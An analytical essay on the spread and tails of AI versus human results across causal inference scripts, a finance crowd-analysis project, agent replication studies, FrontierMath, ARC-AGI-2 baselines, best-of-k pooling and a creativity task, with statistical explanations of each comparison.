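The mean and the upper percentiles depend heavily on how an evaluator treats the crashes. Perrett and colleagues left crashes out of their error figures. An evaluator could also rank them below every other result, or assume that a user whose script crashes falls back on an answer of zero.

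| RMSE | The 17 scripts that ran | All 20, crashes ranked worst | All 20, crashes replaced by zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | under 3.07 | under 3.07 | under 3.07 |
| 75th percentile | 3.07 | 2,573 | about 0.7 |
| 80th percentile | 1,160 | 112 billion | 3.07 |
| 90th percentile | 112 billion | no result | 2,573 |
| Mean | 19.5 billion | undefined | 16.6 billion |

The median hardly changes across the columns because the middle script is always one of the four mediocre ones. The mean of 19.5 billion doesn't represent any script's error, since it is just the sum of the two largest errors divided by 17. If crashes are ranked last, the mean is undefined, but percentiles can still be calculated because they require only a ranking.

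Whether a crash is the worst result depends on how the script is used. It may be the worst in a system that runs overnight with nobody watching. But an analyst at a desk would lose a few minutes to a crash, while a wrong estimate might end up in a published paper. All five extreme scripts did worse than an answer of zero would have done, so crashing and defaulting to zero would have been better. An evaluator who drops the crashes should at least report how many there were.

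The expert entries had no comparable tail. Their RMSEs have a standard deviation of 0.029, so none can be more than about 0.12 from the mean. Even the best AI scripts did worse than the top experts, so the experts were probably better at every percentile (first-order dominance).

The experts did less well on intervals. The entry that used BART, a method that sums many small decision trees, was among the best on RMSE, but its coverage was only about 82%. Two other expert entries had intervals averaging about 5 and 6 standard deviations, far too wide to be useful for an effect of 0.68. The eight better AI scripts had lower coverage and longer intervals than most expert entries. Script 1 (in the paper's numbering) came close to 95% coverage, but its intervals averaged 75 billion standard deviations.

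### How often the extreme failures happen

Five extreme scripts in 20 is a rate of 25%, but 20 scripts are a small sample. The exact 95% binomial interval runs from the rate $p_L$ at which five or more failures would have a chance of only 2.5% to the rate $p_U$ at which five or fewer would:

$$\sum_{k=5}^{20}\binom{20}{k}p_L^k(1-p_L)^{20-k} = 0.025, \qquad \sum_{k=0}^{5}\binom{20}{k}p_U^k(1-p_U)^{20-k} = 0.025.$$

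This gives an interval of 8.7% to 49.1% for the AI scripts' rate of extreme failure. If the three crashes also count as failures, the rate is 40% and the interval is 19% to 64%. The experts had no extreme failures in nine entries, which is compatible with a rate of up to 34%. If five extreme failures were distributed at random among these 29 scripts and entries, all five would be AI scripts 13% of the time, so the comparison with experts alone doesn't establish that Codex fails this way more often. The other 15 contest methods had no extreme failures either. Including them lowers the 13% to 1.4%, but many of them are variants of each other, so they aren't independent.

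More runs would narrow the interval. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents, repeated each pairing of an agent and a model 52 times under fixed conditions. With 52 runs, a 25% failure rate would have an interval from 14% to 39%.

Each RMSE summarises errors that may vary widely across datasets. Script 14, with an RMSE of 3.07, had an average error of −2.8, so it must have missed by a similar amount in the same direction on most datasets. Script 1's RMSE of 219 billion could come from a single miss of 19 trillion in 7,700 datasets, because the errors are squared. Its average error of −2.6 billion is close to what one such miss would give, although large misses in both directions on many datasets could average out to the same number. If there was only one such miss, a user with a single dataset to analyse might be safer with script 1 than with script 14. Percentiles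 of the error across datasets would show which script is usually more accurate.

### The mistakes behind the tail

The eight better scripts all used a free software package for the difficult part. The package implements *causal forests*, a method that Susan Athey and Stefan Wager developed. (Wager had entered two methods of his own in the 2016 contest.) The other twelve scripts built a weighting method from scratch, and nine of them ran.

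The weighting method first estimates each person's probability $p$ of receiving the treatment, given their characteristics. To work out how treated people would have fared without treatment, it then gives each untreated person the weight

$$w = \frac{p}{1-p},$$

so that untreated people who resemble the treated ones count for more. The weight is 1 at a probability of 0.5 and 99 at 0.99. It is about a trillion when the estimated probability differs from 1 only in the twelfth decimal place. The true probabilities in the contest data lay almost entirely between 0.1 and 0.9, so correct weights would rarely exceed 9.

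Four of the nine weighting scripts that ran limit every estimated probability to between 0.01 and 0.99. Another divides by the sum of the weights, which keeps its estimate within the range of the observed outcomes. The largest RMSE among these five is 3.07, while the four scripts with neither safeguard all have RMSEs above 1,000.

Some of them had other mistakes too. Script 1 applied the weights to the treated people, who tend to have the highest estimated probabilities. Script 19 subtracted a list of values for untreated people from a list of a different length for treated people. Perrett and colleagues blame script 11's failure on its division by the share of people treated. But script 17 makes the same division, and they fault it only for its linear models. The more important difference seems to be that script 17 limits its probabilities and script 11 doesn't.

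Script 14 did limit its probabilities and used flexible models, but a comma in its code caused an error. The script added the number of treated people to the sum of everyone's outcomes, when it should have summed only the treated people's outcomes.

Perrett and colleagues also criticise the scripts for using linear models when the instructions listed nonlinearity among the features of the data. That probably explains some of the mediocre results. It doesn't explain the tail, because several of the simple contest methods also used linear models, including one that combined them with weighting, and none had errors in the thousands.

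The three crashes had the same cause. Each script fitted a model to part of the data, then tried to make a prediction for someone in a category missing from that part. In two of the scripts, this happened during the random resampling used to calculate the interval.

### What a plausibility check would remove

A user can tell that an estimate of 19 trillion standard deviations is wrong without knowing the true effect. Suppose the user rejects any estimate more than 2 standard deviations from zero, well beyond the 0.8 that researchers usually call a large effect. Every script with an RMSE above 1,000 must break this rule on at least one dataset. Script 14's estimates averaged around −2.1, so the rule would reject many of them, but a looser limit of 3 would allow most of them.

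If the user discards only the estimates that break the rule, the remaining errors can't be much larger than 3 for typical effects. The largest errors fall from billions to single digits, but the faulty scripts stay in use. If the user discards every script that breaks the rule, 12 of the 20 remain, and eight of those match middling contest entries. The eight discarded scripts now count as runs without a result, so the check makes five hidden failures visible. The user can then ask for another script. At a failure rate of 40%, three scripts in a row would fail 6% of the time, or 26% of the time at the upper end of the interval.

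The range check works here because the mistakes happened to produce implausible numbers. Script 2 omits the division by the share of people treated. Without the extreme weights, that mistake would turn a true effect of 0.68 into about 0.24 when 35% of people are treated, and a range check would not catch it. Testing the script on simulated data with known answers would. Anyone can download such data from the 2016 Atlantic Causal Inference Conference competition as a software package.

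Another option is to run all the scripts and take the median estimate for each dataset. With 12 reasonable scripts and five extreme ones, the median always falls within the range of the reasonable ones. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026), which gave six language models the same data analysis task, suggests combining results in a similar way when the aim is prediction. When the aim is to draw a conclusion from the data, it recommends showing how much the results vary.

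Perrett and colleagues doubt that human checking is enough. They cite a 13-hour disruption at Amazon's cloud business caused by AI-generated code, and a leading law firm's court filing that contained invented cases. These examples are a good reason not to rely on a tired reader, but they are a weaker argument against an automatic limit on estimates, which takes one line of code.

### How far the comparison with experts holds

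The contest entries had probably been through such checks already. The organisers assumed that entrants cared enough about their methods to submit competent versions, and a team could test its script on made-up data before submitting it. Codex's scripts went straight from the model to the 7,700 datasets. The study therefore compares Codex's first drafts with the experts' finished work, and nobody knows what the experts' first drafts were like.

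The organisers were also more forgiving when a human entry failed. Dorie and colleagues report that h2o, an ensemble that was one of the best entries, often failed to run and needed many restarts. They also left out entries whose authors never described their methods, and all of these entries had performed poorly. The two omissions they count were in the other half of the contest, where people analysed 20 datasets themselves, so they may not affect the nine entries used here.

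The nine expert entries came from self-selected specialists, so they are a narrow reference population. The organisers advertised to a mailing list of about 800 people, to machine learning lists and on a popular statistics blog, and the people who entered often had a favourite method to show off. Perrett and colleagues set out to test OpenAI's claim that its models have PhD-level intelligence, and these entrants are a demanding standard for that claim. Most people with a PhD, even in statistics, would not have entered. Jennifer Hill and Marc Scott, who co-wrote the paper, had also helped to organise the contest. According to the paper, Codex never tried BART, a method Hill had introduced to causal inference.

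The human spread also comes from one entry per method, while the AI's comes from repeated attempts. A small spread between experts therefore doesn't show that any one of them would perform consistently over 20 attempts.

Perrett and colleagues expect the objection that a better prompt would have helped. They reply that writing one takes statistical expertise, so the improvement would belong to the person who wrote it. *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (2026) describes a near-repeat of the test with an AI agent that works through an analysis inside a prepared framework. The agent's developers ran it on 231 of the contest datasets, and on ten of them they also tried the same language model with only a prompt. The agent recovered the true effect on nine of the ten, while the prompt-only version did far worse on all ten. This supports both the objection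 and the reply, because preparation clearly matters a great deal and people supplied it. But one miss in ten is compatible with a miss rate as high as 45%, so ten datasets are too few to show much about the agent's tail.

OpenAI has since released newer models, and nobody seems to have repeated the 20-script test with one of them. The results indicate that in 2026, an unchecked script from this model was a poor substitute for an expert's finished program, a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests. They don't show that AI results generally vary more than human ones. In a larger study of market data, results from 158 AI runs varied less than those from 164 research teams.

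## A market data study: 158 AI runs and 164 research teams

The organisers of the causal inference contest knew the true effects, so they could measure each script's error. Because the true answer is unknown in most research, Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026) used human practice as the standard in *AI “Errors”*. They gave an AI agent a finance project that 164 research teams had already completed, collected results from 158 runs, and compared their distribution with that of the teams' results.

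The human results come from #fincap (the Finance Crowd Analysis Project), which Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues (2024) described in *Nonstandard Errors*. The title refers to the variation between researchers who analyse the same data, which comes on top of the standard error from sampling. All the teams received the same records of 720 million trades in futures on the EURO STOXX 50, an index of large companies in the euro area. They tested six hypotheses, each stating that some feature of this market had not changed over time, and reported their estimate of the average change per year in percent. The features were:

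1. market efficiency, meaning how closely prices follow a random walk
2. the realised spread on market orders, a trading cost that is also the gross profit of the trader on the other side
3. clients' share of trading volume, clients being the customers of the exchange's member firms
4. the realised spread that clients pay
5. the share of client trades that come from orders executed at once
6. clients' trading revenue relative to their volume

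The data mark client trades and immediate orders directly, so the third and fifth features are simple to calculate. For the others, a team has to choose or build a measure. Even the simple ones involve decisions, such as whether to use daily or yearly figures and what to do with outliers.

### An agent that never saw the data

Huang and colleagues built their agent on a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fixed in December 2025. A confidentiality agreement with the exchange's owner kept them from sending the trades to OpenAI, so they gave the model the teams' instructions, a description of the data and a few sample lines. The model then wrote a program, which the researchers ran on their own computers. If the program crashed or left out an estimate, the model received the error message and tried to fix the code, up to eight times.

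This loop repairs crashes like the three among Codex's 20 scripts. But it checks only that the estimates exist, are finite and aren't suspiciously zero, so it would accept an estimated change of a million percent a year. The human teams could look at the data and investigate a strange result before they submitted it.

An early version of *Nonstandard Errors* has been online since 2021, so GPT-5.2's training data may include it. The model was instructed not to use the paper. Huang and colleagues also gave it the first half of three passages from the paper and asked it to continue them. None of its continuations reproduced the original, which is evidence against word-for-word recall of those passages. But as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, a model can learn a paper's findings without being able to recite its text. GPT-5.2's continuation of the abstract did end with a reference to finance,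 which does not appear in the half it received.

### Percentiles of the estimates

| Change per year (%) | Group | 10th | 50th | 90th | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | AI | −4.1 | −0.2 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| | People | −23.7 | −1.1 | 3.7 | 446.3 |
| Clients' share of volume | AI | −3.7 | −3.7 | −3.7 | −3.7 |
| | People | −3.8 | −3.3 | −0.1 | −3.5 |
| Spread that clients pay | AI | −9.3 | −0.8 | 6.8 | −2.2 |
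| | People | −6.7 | 0.1 | 20.4 | −38,276.1 |
| Clients' immediate orders | AI | −0.2 | 0.5 | 120.0 | 65.8 |
| | People | −1.6 | 0.0 | 1.0 | −3.5 |

Because there is no true value to measure loss against, these percentiles don't rank results from worst to best. An estimate in the tail is unusual but not necessarily wrong, and neither the AI runs nor the research teams can dominate the other.

Some of the tail estimates are clearly absurd, though. The human mean of −38,276% for the spread that clients pay comes almost entirely from one team, which reported −6,275,383%. The mean of the other 163 teams is −11.6%, and the median of all 164 is 0.1%. The team's estimate is probably so extreme because realised spreads can be close to zero or negative, and a percentage change from such a number can be almost any size. Similarly, the human mean for market efficiency is positive only because one team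 estimated 74,491%.

The AI runs gave nearly the same results for clients' share of volume. The 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles all round to −3.7%, and all runs lie between −5.8% and −1.8%.

Clients' use of immediate orders is equally simple to calculate, but the AI estimates have the longer upper tail. At least one run in ten reported growth of 120% a year or more, and the largest estimate was 981%. Huang and colleagues note this tail without explaining it. One possible cause is that the field marking immediate orders exists only from November 2009, after the data begin. A program that treated the missing entries as "no" would count almost no immediate orders in the early months and then show a very large rise.

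In a short post also titled *AI “Errors”*, Menkveld sums up the difference as "You can tell it’s AI. No left tail." That is true of the most extreme results, but for the spread that clients pay, the AI's 10th percentile is lower than the human one. The human results extend further only below that percentile.

### The Anderson-Darling test

To decide whether the two distributions differ by more than chance, Huang and colleagues used the two-sample *Anderson-Darling test*. Let $F(x)$ be the share of human results at or below $x$, $G(x)$ the same share for the AI, and $H(x)$ the share when both groups are pooled. With $n$ human and $m$ AI results, the statistic is

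$$A^2 = \frac{nm}{n+m}\int \frac{\left(F(x)-G(x)\right)^2}{H(x)\left(1-H(x)\right)}\,dH(x).$$

The numerator measures how far apart the two groups are at each value. The denominator is small near both ends of the pooled distribution, which gives differences in the tails extra weight. Dividing by it multiplies a squared gap by 4 at the pooled median and by about 101 at the 99th percentile. Analysts usually rescale the result so that it averages zero when both samples come from the same distribution. On that scale, chance alone produces a value above about 3.75 only 1% of the time.

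The test found a difference for every feature except the realised spread on market orders, which had a value of 0.87. The values for the other five were 5.4 for the spread that clients pay, 11.6 for market efficiency, 14.2 for clients' trading revenue, 52.0 for immediate orders and 73.5 for clients' share of volume.

The test statistic is largest for clients' share of volume, even though the medians differ by only 0.4 percentage points. This is because the AI results are so close together. At least 90% of them lie below −3.6%, compared with at most a quarter of the human ones. The test measures how easily one can tell the two groups apart, and a small but consistent difference makes that easy. It also uses only the order of the results, so the estimate of −6,275,383% affects the statistic no more than any other lowest value would.

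### Tracing the gap to choices

Huang and colleagues then looked for the choices that caused the differences. Menkveld and colleagues had already listed the main choices for each feature, with the common options for each. Market efficiency has seven, and combining their options gives

$$2 \times 2 \times 3 \times 4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 5 = 1{,}440$$

possible analyses. Huang and colleagues matched every human and AI analysis to the closest one on the list and replaced the reported estimate with the one that this analysis gives. The teams had described their choices in a survey. For the AI runs, GPT-5.2 read the code in a separate step and classified the choices.

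The next step is *quantile regression*, which estimates how a percentile of the results depends on something else. Let $D$ be 1 for analyses that made a certain choice and 0 for the rest. For the percentile $\tau$, the regression is

$$Q(\tau \mid D) = \alpha(\tau) + \beta(\tau)\,D.$$

With a single yes-or-no variable, $\beta(\tau)$ is just the difference between the two groups at that percentile. A choice can separate AI from people only if it changes the results and one side makes it more often. Huang and colleagues therefore multiply the two:

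$$\text{importance} = \beta(\tau) \times (w_{AI} - w_{H}),$$

where $w_{AI}$ and $w_{H}$ are the shares of AI and human analyses that made the choice.

They tested the method on an invented case with two choices, each between left and right. Going right raises the average result by 8 at the first choice and by 2 at the second. At each choice, people go right 40% of the time and the AI 60%. In 250 simulated analyses per side, going right raised the median by 8.06 at the first choice and 2.48 at the second. Multiplying these by the 0.20 difference in frequency gives 1.61 and 0.50, so the method correctly identifies the first choice as the main cause.

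The products can be used to rank the choices, but they don't add up to the whole gap. In the invented case, the products sum to 2.1, while the gap between the true medians is 2.9 (about 2.6 for people and 5.5 for the AI). Huang and colleagues also warn that each regression includes only one choice, so part of a choice's apparent effect may come from other choices that tend to go with it.

### Trend lines and relative changes

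For market efficiency, the most important choice was how to calculate the yearly change. All 158 AI runs fitted a straight line to the measure over time. Only 36% of the teams did so, while 58% calculated the percentage change from each period to the next and averaged these relative changes. At the median, the importance is 1.42 for the trend line and 1.64 for relative changes, but these values largely reflect the same difference. The next largest value, 0.47, is for the time spans over which the efficiency measure compares price movements. The importance of leaving outliers unchanged is 0.20. No AI run removed or limited outliers, whereas 34% of the teams did.

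(These values are in interquartile ranges, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Huang and colleagues sometimes call them percentages, but one effect for clients' share of volume is 324, almost twice the distance between the lowest and highest estimates for that feature.)

The human teams' results on market efficiency have a long tail mainly because some teams averaged relative changes from day to day. Daily sampling lowers the 25th percentile by 1,560 interquartile ranges and barely changes the 75th. About a third of the teams sampled daily, compared with two of the 158 AI runs.

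Huang and colleagues explain this tail with an inequality. If $X_t$ is the measure on day $t$, they argue that

$$E\!\left(\frac{X_t}{X_{t-1}}\right) E\!\left(\frac{X_{t-1}}{X_{t-2}}\right) \le E\!\left(\frac{X_t}{X_{t-2}}\right),$$

so that compounding average daily changes understates the change over a longer period. But this holds only if successive changes are uncorrelated or tend to go in the same direction. Suppose that clients' share of volume alternates between 40% and 50%. The daily changes are +25% and −20%, which average +2.5% although the share has no trend. Adding that up over 250 trading days gives growth of 625% a year. The recomputed estimates for clients' share of volume do err upwards, with a 90th percentile of 144% for people and −3.8% for the AI. For market efficiency many human estimates fall below −100% a year, which is impossible for a positive quantity, so the measures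 there probably crossed zero.

Averaging daily relative changes is a poor method for a noisy series, and GPT-5.2 was right to avoid it. Huang and colleagues agree, and describe the missing tail as a case of AI undoing a human bias.

It also complicates their argument about memorised text. They expect that any knowledge of #fincap would have made the AI's choices more human, so the true differences would be larger than the measured ones. But *Nonstandard Errors* had identified relative changes as a major source of disagreement between teams. A model trained on that finding might well avoid the method, which would make its choices less human.

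The recomputed estimates differ for all six features, with test values from 15 to 107, but they don't fully match the results that the teams and the AI reported. The 10th percentile of human estimates for market efficiency is −23.7% as reported and −13,894% as recomputed. Huang and colleagues suspect that teams adjusted their treatment of outliers until extreme results disappeared. For immediate orders, recomputing lowers the AI's 90th percentile from 120% to −0.5% and raises the human one from 1% to 103%. The AI's long upper tail in the reported results for immediate orders, the only one it has, must therefore come from something in the code that the list of choices doesn't cover and the method cannot trace.

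The paper's appendix gives an alternative method, which drops all analyses that made a given choice and repeats the Anderson-Darling test. For market efficiency, this method ranks keeping all trading days as the main cause of the difference between AI and human results, because dropping the analyses that kept them all reduces the statistic from 107 to 3.5. But only 27 teams and one AI run excluded any days, so the repeated test compares 27 human results with one AI result.

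### Agreement without an answer key

Huang and colleagues define an AI error as a systematic deviation from the human distribution. They say that some human decisions are debatable, and they take no position on whether the AI's deviations are right or wrong. O’Donovan (2026), in discussion slides on *AI “Errors”*, points out that a gap could arise because the AI failed, the people failed or the question was vague. He suggests reserving the word "error" for clear mistakes, such as wrong units or broken code, and calling the rest divergences.

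The narrow AI spread is also weak evidence of accuracy. If a true value exists, then

$$\text{average squared error} = (\text{mean estimate} - \text{true value})^2 + \text{variance}.$$

When runs agree, the variance is small, but the first term is still unknown. For clients' share of volume, the AI estimates have a standard deviation of 0.4, so the standard error of their mean is $0.4/\sqrt{158} = 0.03$. A naive 95% interval would run from about −3.8% to −3.6% and exclude the human median of −3.3%. But runs of one model share its systematic errors, so this interval does not account for bias in the model's usual method. Agreement among human teams has the same weakness where they learned the same method, as the popularity of relative changes shows.

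O'Donovan adds that the narrower spread may be partly mechanical, because the runs resemble one judge sentencing on different days, while the teams resemble a group of judges. He also notes that four stages of peer review in #fincap reduced the distance between the teams' 25th and 75th percentiles by 47%, and between the 10th and 90th by 68%. The AI agent had no equivalent of this review, since its repair loop responded only to technical faults.

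Huang and colleagues also considered whether weak human entries caused the gap. They kept only teams in the top quarter on researchers' credentials, reproducible code and reviewers' ratings, which left eight. For market efficiency, the median of these eight was −4.5%, close to −4.8% for all teams and far from 3.5% for the AI (all recomputed). The gap in the middle of the distribution therefore remains, but the human estimates vary much less. For both kinds of realised spread, the middle half of the eight human estimates covers a narrower range than the middle half of the AI's, so the finding that AI varies less doesn't hold for these two measures against the best teams. Eight entries have only a 34% chance of including any from the worst 5% of such teams, so they show little about the tails.

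### Other models, other habits

Huang and colleagues repeated the market efficiency analysis with three earlier OpenAI models, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. In slides from June 2026, they conclude that these models and GPT-5.2 share an empirical style. This is convincing for data cleaning, because none of the four models' 620 runs treated outliers and only one removed the opening and closing periods of trading. But the models differed on the choice that mattered most, whether to use relative changes. The three earlier models used them in 169 of their 462 runs (about 37%) and GPT-5.2 in none of its 158, so the earlier models were closer to people than to GPT-5.2 on this choice.

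Newer models' results may also have narrower tails than people's on other tasks. Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (2026) presents a study by Serafin Grundl, who gave the same causal inference tasks to economists and to agents running GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6. The median estimates were generally similar, but the human distributions had wider tails.

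*Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a narrow spread can reflect habit. The study had 150 agents, based on two of Anthropic's Claude models, analyze ten years of trades in a fund that tracks the US S&P 500 index. These agents could examine the data, but 85% still left outliers alone and none averaged relative changes. The instructions included an example of a steady yearly decline, which may have encouraged trend lines. To measure market efficiency, 87 of the 100 agents based on Sonnet 4.6 used the correlation between successive price movements, while all 50 agents based on Opus 4.6 compared the variance of price movements over short and long periods. Someone who ran only the Opus agents would have seen complete agreement, even though most Sonnet agents chose a different measure.

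When Gao and Xiao asked whether daily trading volume had changed, 90 agents measured it in dollars and found growth of about 6.1% a year. The other 60 counted shares and found a decline of about 4.6%. Both answers are defensible because the fund's price roughly doubled over the period. Within each group, the middle half of the estimates covered no more than 0.25 percentage points, so a user who saw only one group's estimates would have had no sign that the question was ambiguous.

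Gao and Xiao then showed every agent the five highest-rated reports and let it revise its work. For the gap between buying and selling prices, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the estimates fell from 0.43 percentage points to 0.008. For volume, on which the top reports differed, 91% of the agents changed their measure, with many switching in each direction between dollars and shares. Gao and Xiao judge that the revisions made the estimates more similar without making them more correct.

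## Mathematics, puzzles and creative tasks: best human results and best AI results

The AI agents in the market data studies often agreed closely with each other. Such a narrow spread is usually an advantage when every result counts, but it can be a disadvantage in mathematics or invention, where one correct proof or one good idea may be enough. In those cases the upper tail of quality is what matters, and the comparison between humans and AI depends heavily on how many attempts each gets.

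Suppose that single attempts follow a normal curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $k$ independent attempts is then, on average, $\mu + m_k\sigma$, where

$$m_k = k\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{k-1}\,dx$$

and $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and distribution function of the standard normal curve. The value of $m_k$ is 0.56 for two attempts, 1.42 for eight and 2.51 for a hundred. The best of eight therefore lies on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, which is about the 92nd percentile of single attempts.

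Because the gain is proportional to $\sigma$, extra attempts help the side with the wider spread more. Suppose an AI system has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while people have a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 2. The AI does better on average on single attempts. With two attempts each, people have a slightly higher expected best score (0.63 against 0.56), and with eight the gap widens (2.35 against 1.42).

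### Eight teams and 23 problems

FrontierMath is a benchmark of original mathematics problems that range from undergraduate to research level. Epoch AI, the research institute that made it, held a contest at MIT in 2025 to measure how well people do on it. About 40 strong undergraduates and subject specialists competed in eight teams of four or five. Each team had 4.5 hours for 23 problems and could use the internet but not generative AI.

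The eight teams each solved between 13% and 26% of the problems, and 19% on average. OpenAI's o4-mini-medium, then the leading AI system on the benchmark, made one attempt at each problem and solved five, or 22%, slightly more than the average team. Between them, the teams solved eight different problems, or 35%, well above the AI's result.

If every team had an independent 19% chance on every problem, the combined figure would be much higher:

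$$1 - (1 - 0.19)^8 = 0.81.$$

The formula gives about 19 problems instead of eight because it assumes that the problems were equally hard, and they were not. If each team has a chance $p_j$ of solving problem $j$, the expected share of problems solved by at least one of the eight teams is the average of $1-(1-p_j)^8$ over all problems. For a given average $p_j$, this is largest when all the problems are equally hard. The eight teams produced about 35 correct answers in total, all on the same eight problems, so on average more than four teams solved each of these, and nobody solved the other 15. The best team solved six problems, so the other seven teams together added only two.

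Epoch thought the fairest human figure for the contest was between 20% and 30%. The average team was at a disadvantage because none of the eight teams had specialists in all four advanced fields. But the combined figure counts a problem as solved if any team solved it, which gives people up to eight attempts per problem, and o4-mini did not get the same advantage. In a preliminary test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the same five problems as o4-mini, so combining the two models' results would not have raised the score.

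The contest was also too small to settle the comparison. Five successes out of 23 give a 95% interval of 7% to 44%, which includes both the average team's score and the teams' combined score.

Extending the result to the whole benchmark is harder still, because research-level problems made up 70% of the contest but only 40% of FrontierMath. When Epoch reweighted the results to match FrontierMath, the average team's score rose to about 30% and the combined score to 52%. The same adjustment put o4-mini at about 37%, although it scored only 19% on the full benchmark. If the adjustment overstated the human scores by the same factor, the corrected scores would be about 15% and 27%. Epoch considered 30% to 50% the most informative human baseline but acknowledged that the adjustment might not be sound.

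AI systems have since far exceeded these scores. By September 2026, they had saturated even FrontierMath's hardest tier, so it no longer distinguishes between the best systems.

### A human score of 100% that nobody achieved

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports tests in which 407 people succeeded in 62% of 13,405 attempts. The researchers kept a puzzle only if at least two people had solved all or part of it within two tries. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on the next benchmark in the series, describes this as a check for "100% solvability".

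The leaderboard of ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, lists this as a score of 100% for a "human panel", alongside the scores of AI systems. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out that no single person is known to have achieved that score. For the older ARC-AGI-1, the leaderboard gives 98%, which one person did score on the full set of 100 private tasks.

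ARC Prize's web page gives the average participant's score as 60% but does not make clear which tasks this covers. Chollet and colleagues report that people solved 66% of the test grids they attempted, or 75% when the results are averaged by task. The forum post estimates a score of 53% or less on the 120 tasks that ARC Prize uses to rank AI systems, because nine or ten people tried each task and an average of 4.8 solved it.

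| Test | Who tried | Average (%) | Best (%) | Solved by at least one (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath contest | 8 teams | 19 | 26 | 35 |
| ARC-AGI-1, private tasks | 2 people | 97.5 | 98 | 100 |
| ARC-AGI-1, public tasks | 10 crowd workers per task | 64 | not given | 99 |
| ARC-AGI-1, 2020 contest | competing programs | not given | 20 | 49 |
| ARC-AGI-2, ranking tasks | 9 or 10 people per task | about 50 | not given | 100 |

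The 100% for ARC-AGI-2 is partly due to selection, because the researchers removed every puzzle that fewer than two people had solved. Some very hard puzzles will have passed by luck. If only one person in nine can solve a puzzle and nine people try it, at least two will succeed 26% of the time.

The average is also flawed, because participants earned $5 for each correct task and had only 90 minutes, which gave them a reason to skip hard puzzles. The forum post also considers whether some puzzles have several valid answers, so that even a perfect solver would often miss the intended one. This can't be true of most of them, since Google's Gemini Deep Think later scored 85%, which is 15 points below the human panel but far above the average participant.

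Chollet and colleagues interpreted combined scores differently for programs than for people. In a 2020 contest on ARC-AGI-1, the best program solved 20% of the private tasks, and all the entries together solved 49%. The researchers took the 49% as a sign that nearly half of the tasks were open to brute-force search, not as AI's score. By that standard, the human panel's combined 100% shows that the puzzles are solvable, and a single AI system's score should be compared with a single person's.

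### Luck in the best of many runs

Pooling can also help AI, because different models get different questions right. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) estimated how well a perfect selector would do if it sent each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly. They ran 21 language models ten times on every question in 16 benchmarks. Most of the researchers work at Martian, a company known for software that routes questions between models, so the size of the gain from pooling matters to their business.

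The obvious method is to take the highest success rate that any model achieved on each question. It overstates the result because it counts luck as skill. Suppose all 21 models have a true success rate of 50% on some question. If $F(g)$ is the chance that one model gets at most $g$ of its ten runs right, the best observed result will average

$$\sum_{g=0}^{9}\left(1 - F(g)^{21}\right) = 7.9$$

out of ten. The selector seems to have found a model that is right 79% of the time, but on new runs the chosen model would be right half the time.

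To correct for this, Fowler and colleagues calculated the inflated figure for different numbers of runs and extrapolated to an unlimited number, where luck averages out. They compared the results with a separate statistical model of each question's difficulty and each language model's strengths. The correction lowers the perfect selector's average accuracy from 89.4% to 88.8%. On BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, it lowers the figure from 53.6% to 49.1%. The best single model there scored 35.8%, so about a quarter of the apparent gain was luck. The average correction is small because luck has no effect on questions that a model always or never gets right. It is also uncertain, since their simulations needed about 50 runs before the bias shrank predictably.

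The paper's headline figure, an 82% reduction in errors, comes from a more generous setup. All 21 models answer every question ten times, and an infallible judge picks a correct answer if there is one among the 210. Average accuracy rises from 82.4% for the best single models to 95.2%, which removes 73% of the errors. The 82% is the average of the 16 separate reductions, so a rise from 97.4% to 100% on one easy benchmark counts as a 100% reduction. The average cost is about 55 times as high, even if the judge is free.

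On some tests, a best-of-$k$ score depends mostly on the judge that picks the right answer from the $k$ attempts. GPQA Diamond's science questions each have four possible answers. When a question counted as solved if any run got it right, one run of each model was enough for a score of 100%, but 21 random guesses would include the right answer 99.8% of the time. Best-of-$k$ results are useful when someone can check an answer easily, for example by running a program's tests. A user who has no such check may need every run to succeed, in which case each extra run makes a failure more likely.

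### Unusual uses for a box

Psychologists often measure creativity with the alternate uses task, in which people think of unusual uses for everyday objects. Koivisto and Grassini (2023), in *Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task*, gave it to 256 people, who had 30 seconds for each object (a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle). ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4 and Copy.ai each did the same task in 11 sessions. Six raters scored the ideas from 1 to 5 without knowing that some came from AI. A program measured the semantic distance between each idea and the object, meaning how rarely the words occur in similar contexts.

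The chatbots' ideas had an average rating of 2.91, compared with 2.47 for people's ideas. For the best idea per object, the averages were 3.61 and 3.18. The difference was clearest in the lower tail, where even the best idea scored below 2 in 7% of the human trials but in none of the chatbots' 132 trials.

The claim in the title rests on the highest score for each of the four objects on each of the two measures. People had six of these eight top scores. But there were 256 people and only 33 chatbot sessions, so people would be expected to have about seven of the eight if both groups followed the same distribution. The six top scores are therefore no evidence that the best people are better than the best chatbot sessions. When the ratings are averaged over the four objects, the best chatbot session beat the best person by 4.63 to 4.25, although the best person was slightly ahead on semantic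 distance.

Within a trial, each additional idea lowered the average rating by 0.09 points and raised the best rating by 0.14. The rise in the best rating is consistent with taking the best of $k$ ideas, which tends to give a higher maximum as $k$ grows. The article originally reported that more ideas also lowered the best rating, but Koivisto and Grassini (2024) corrected this in *Author Correction*, tracing it to an error in their code.

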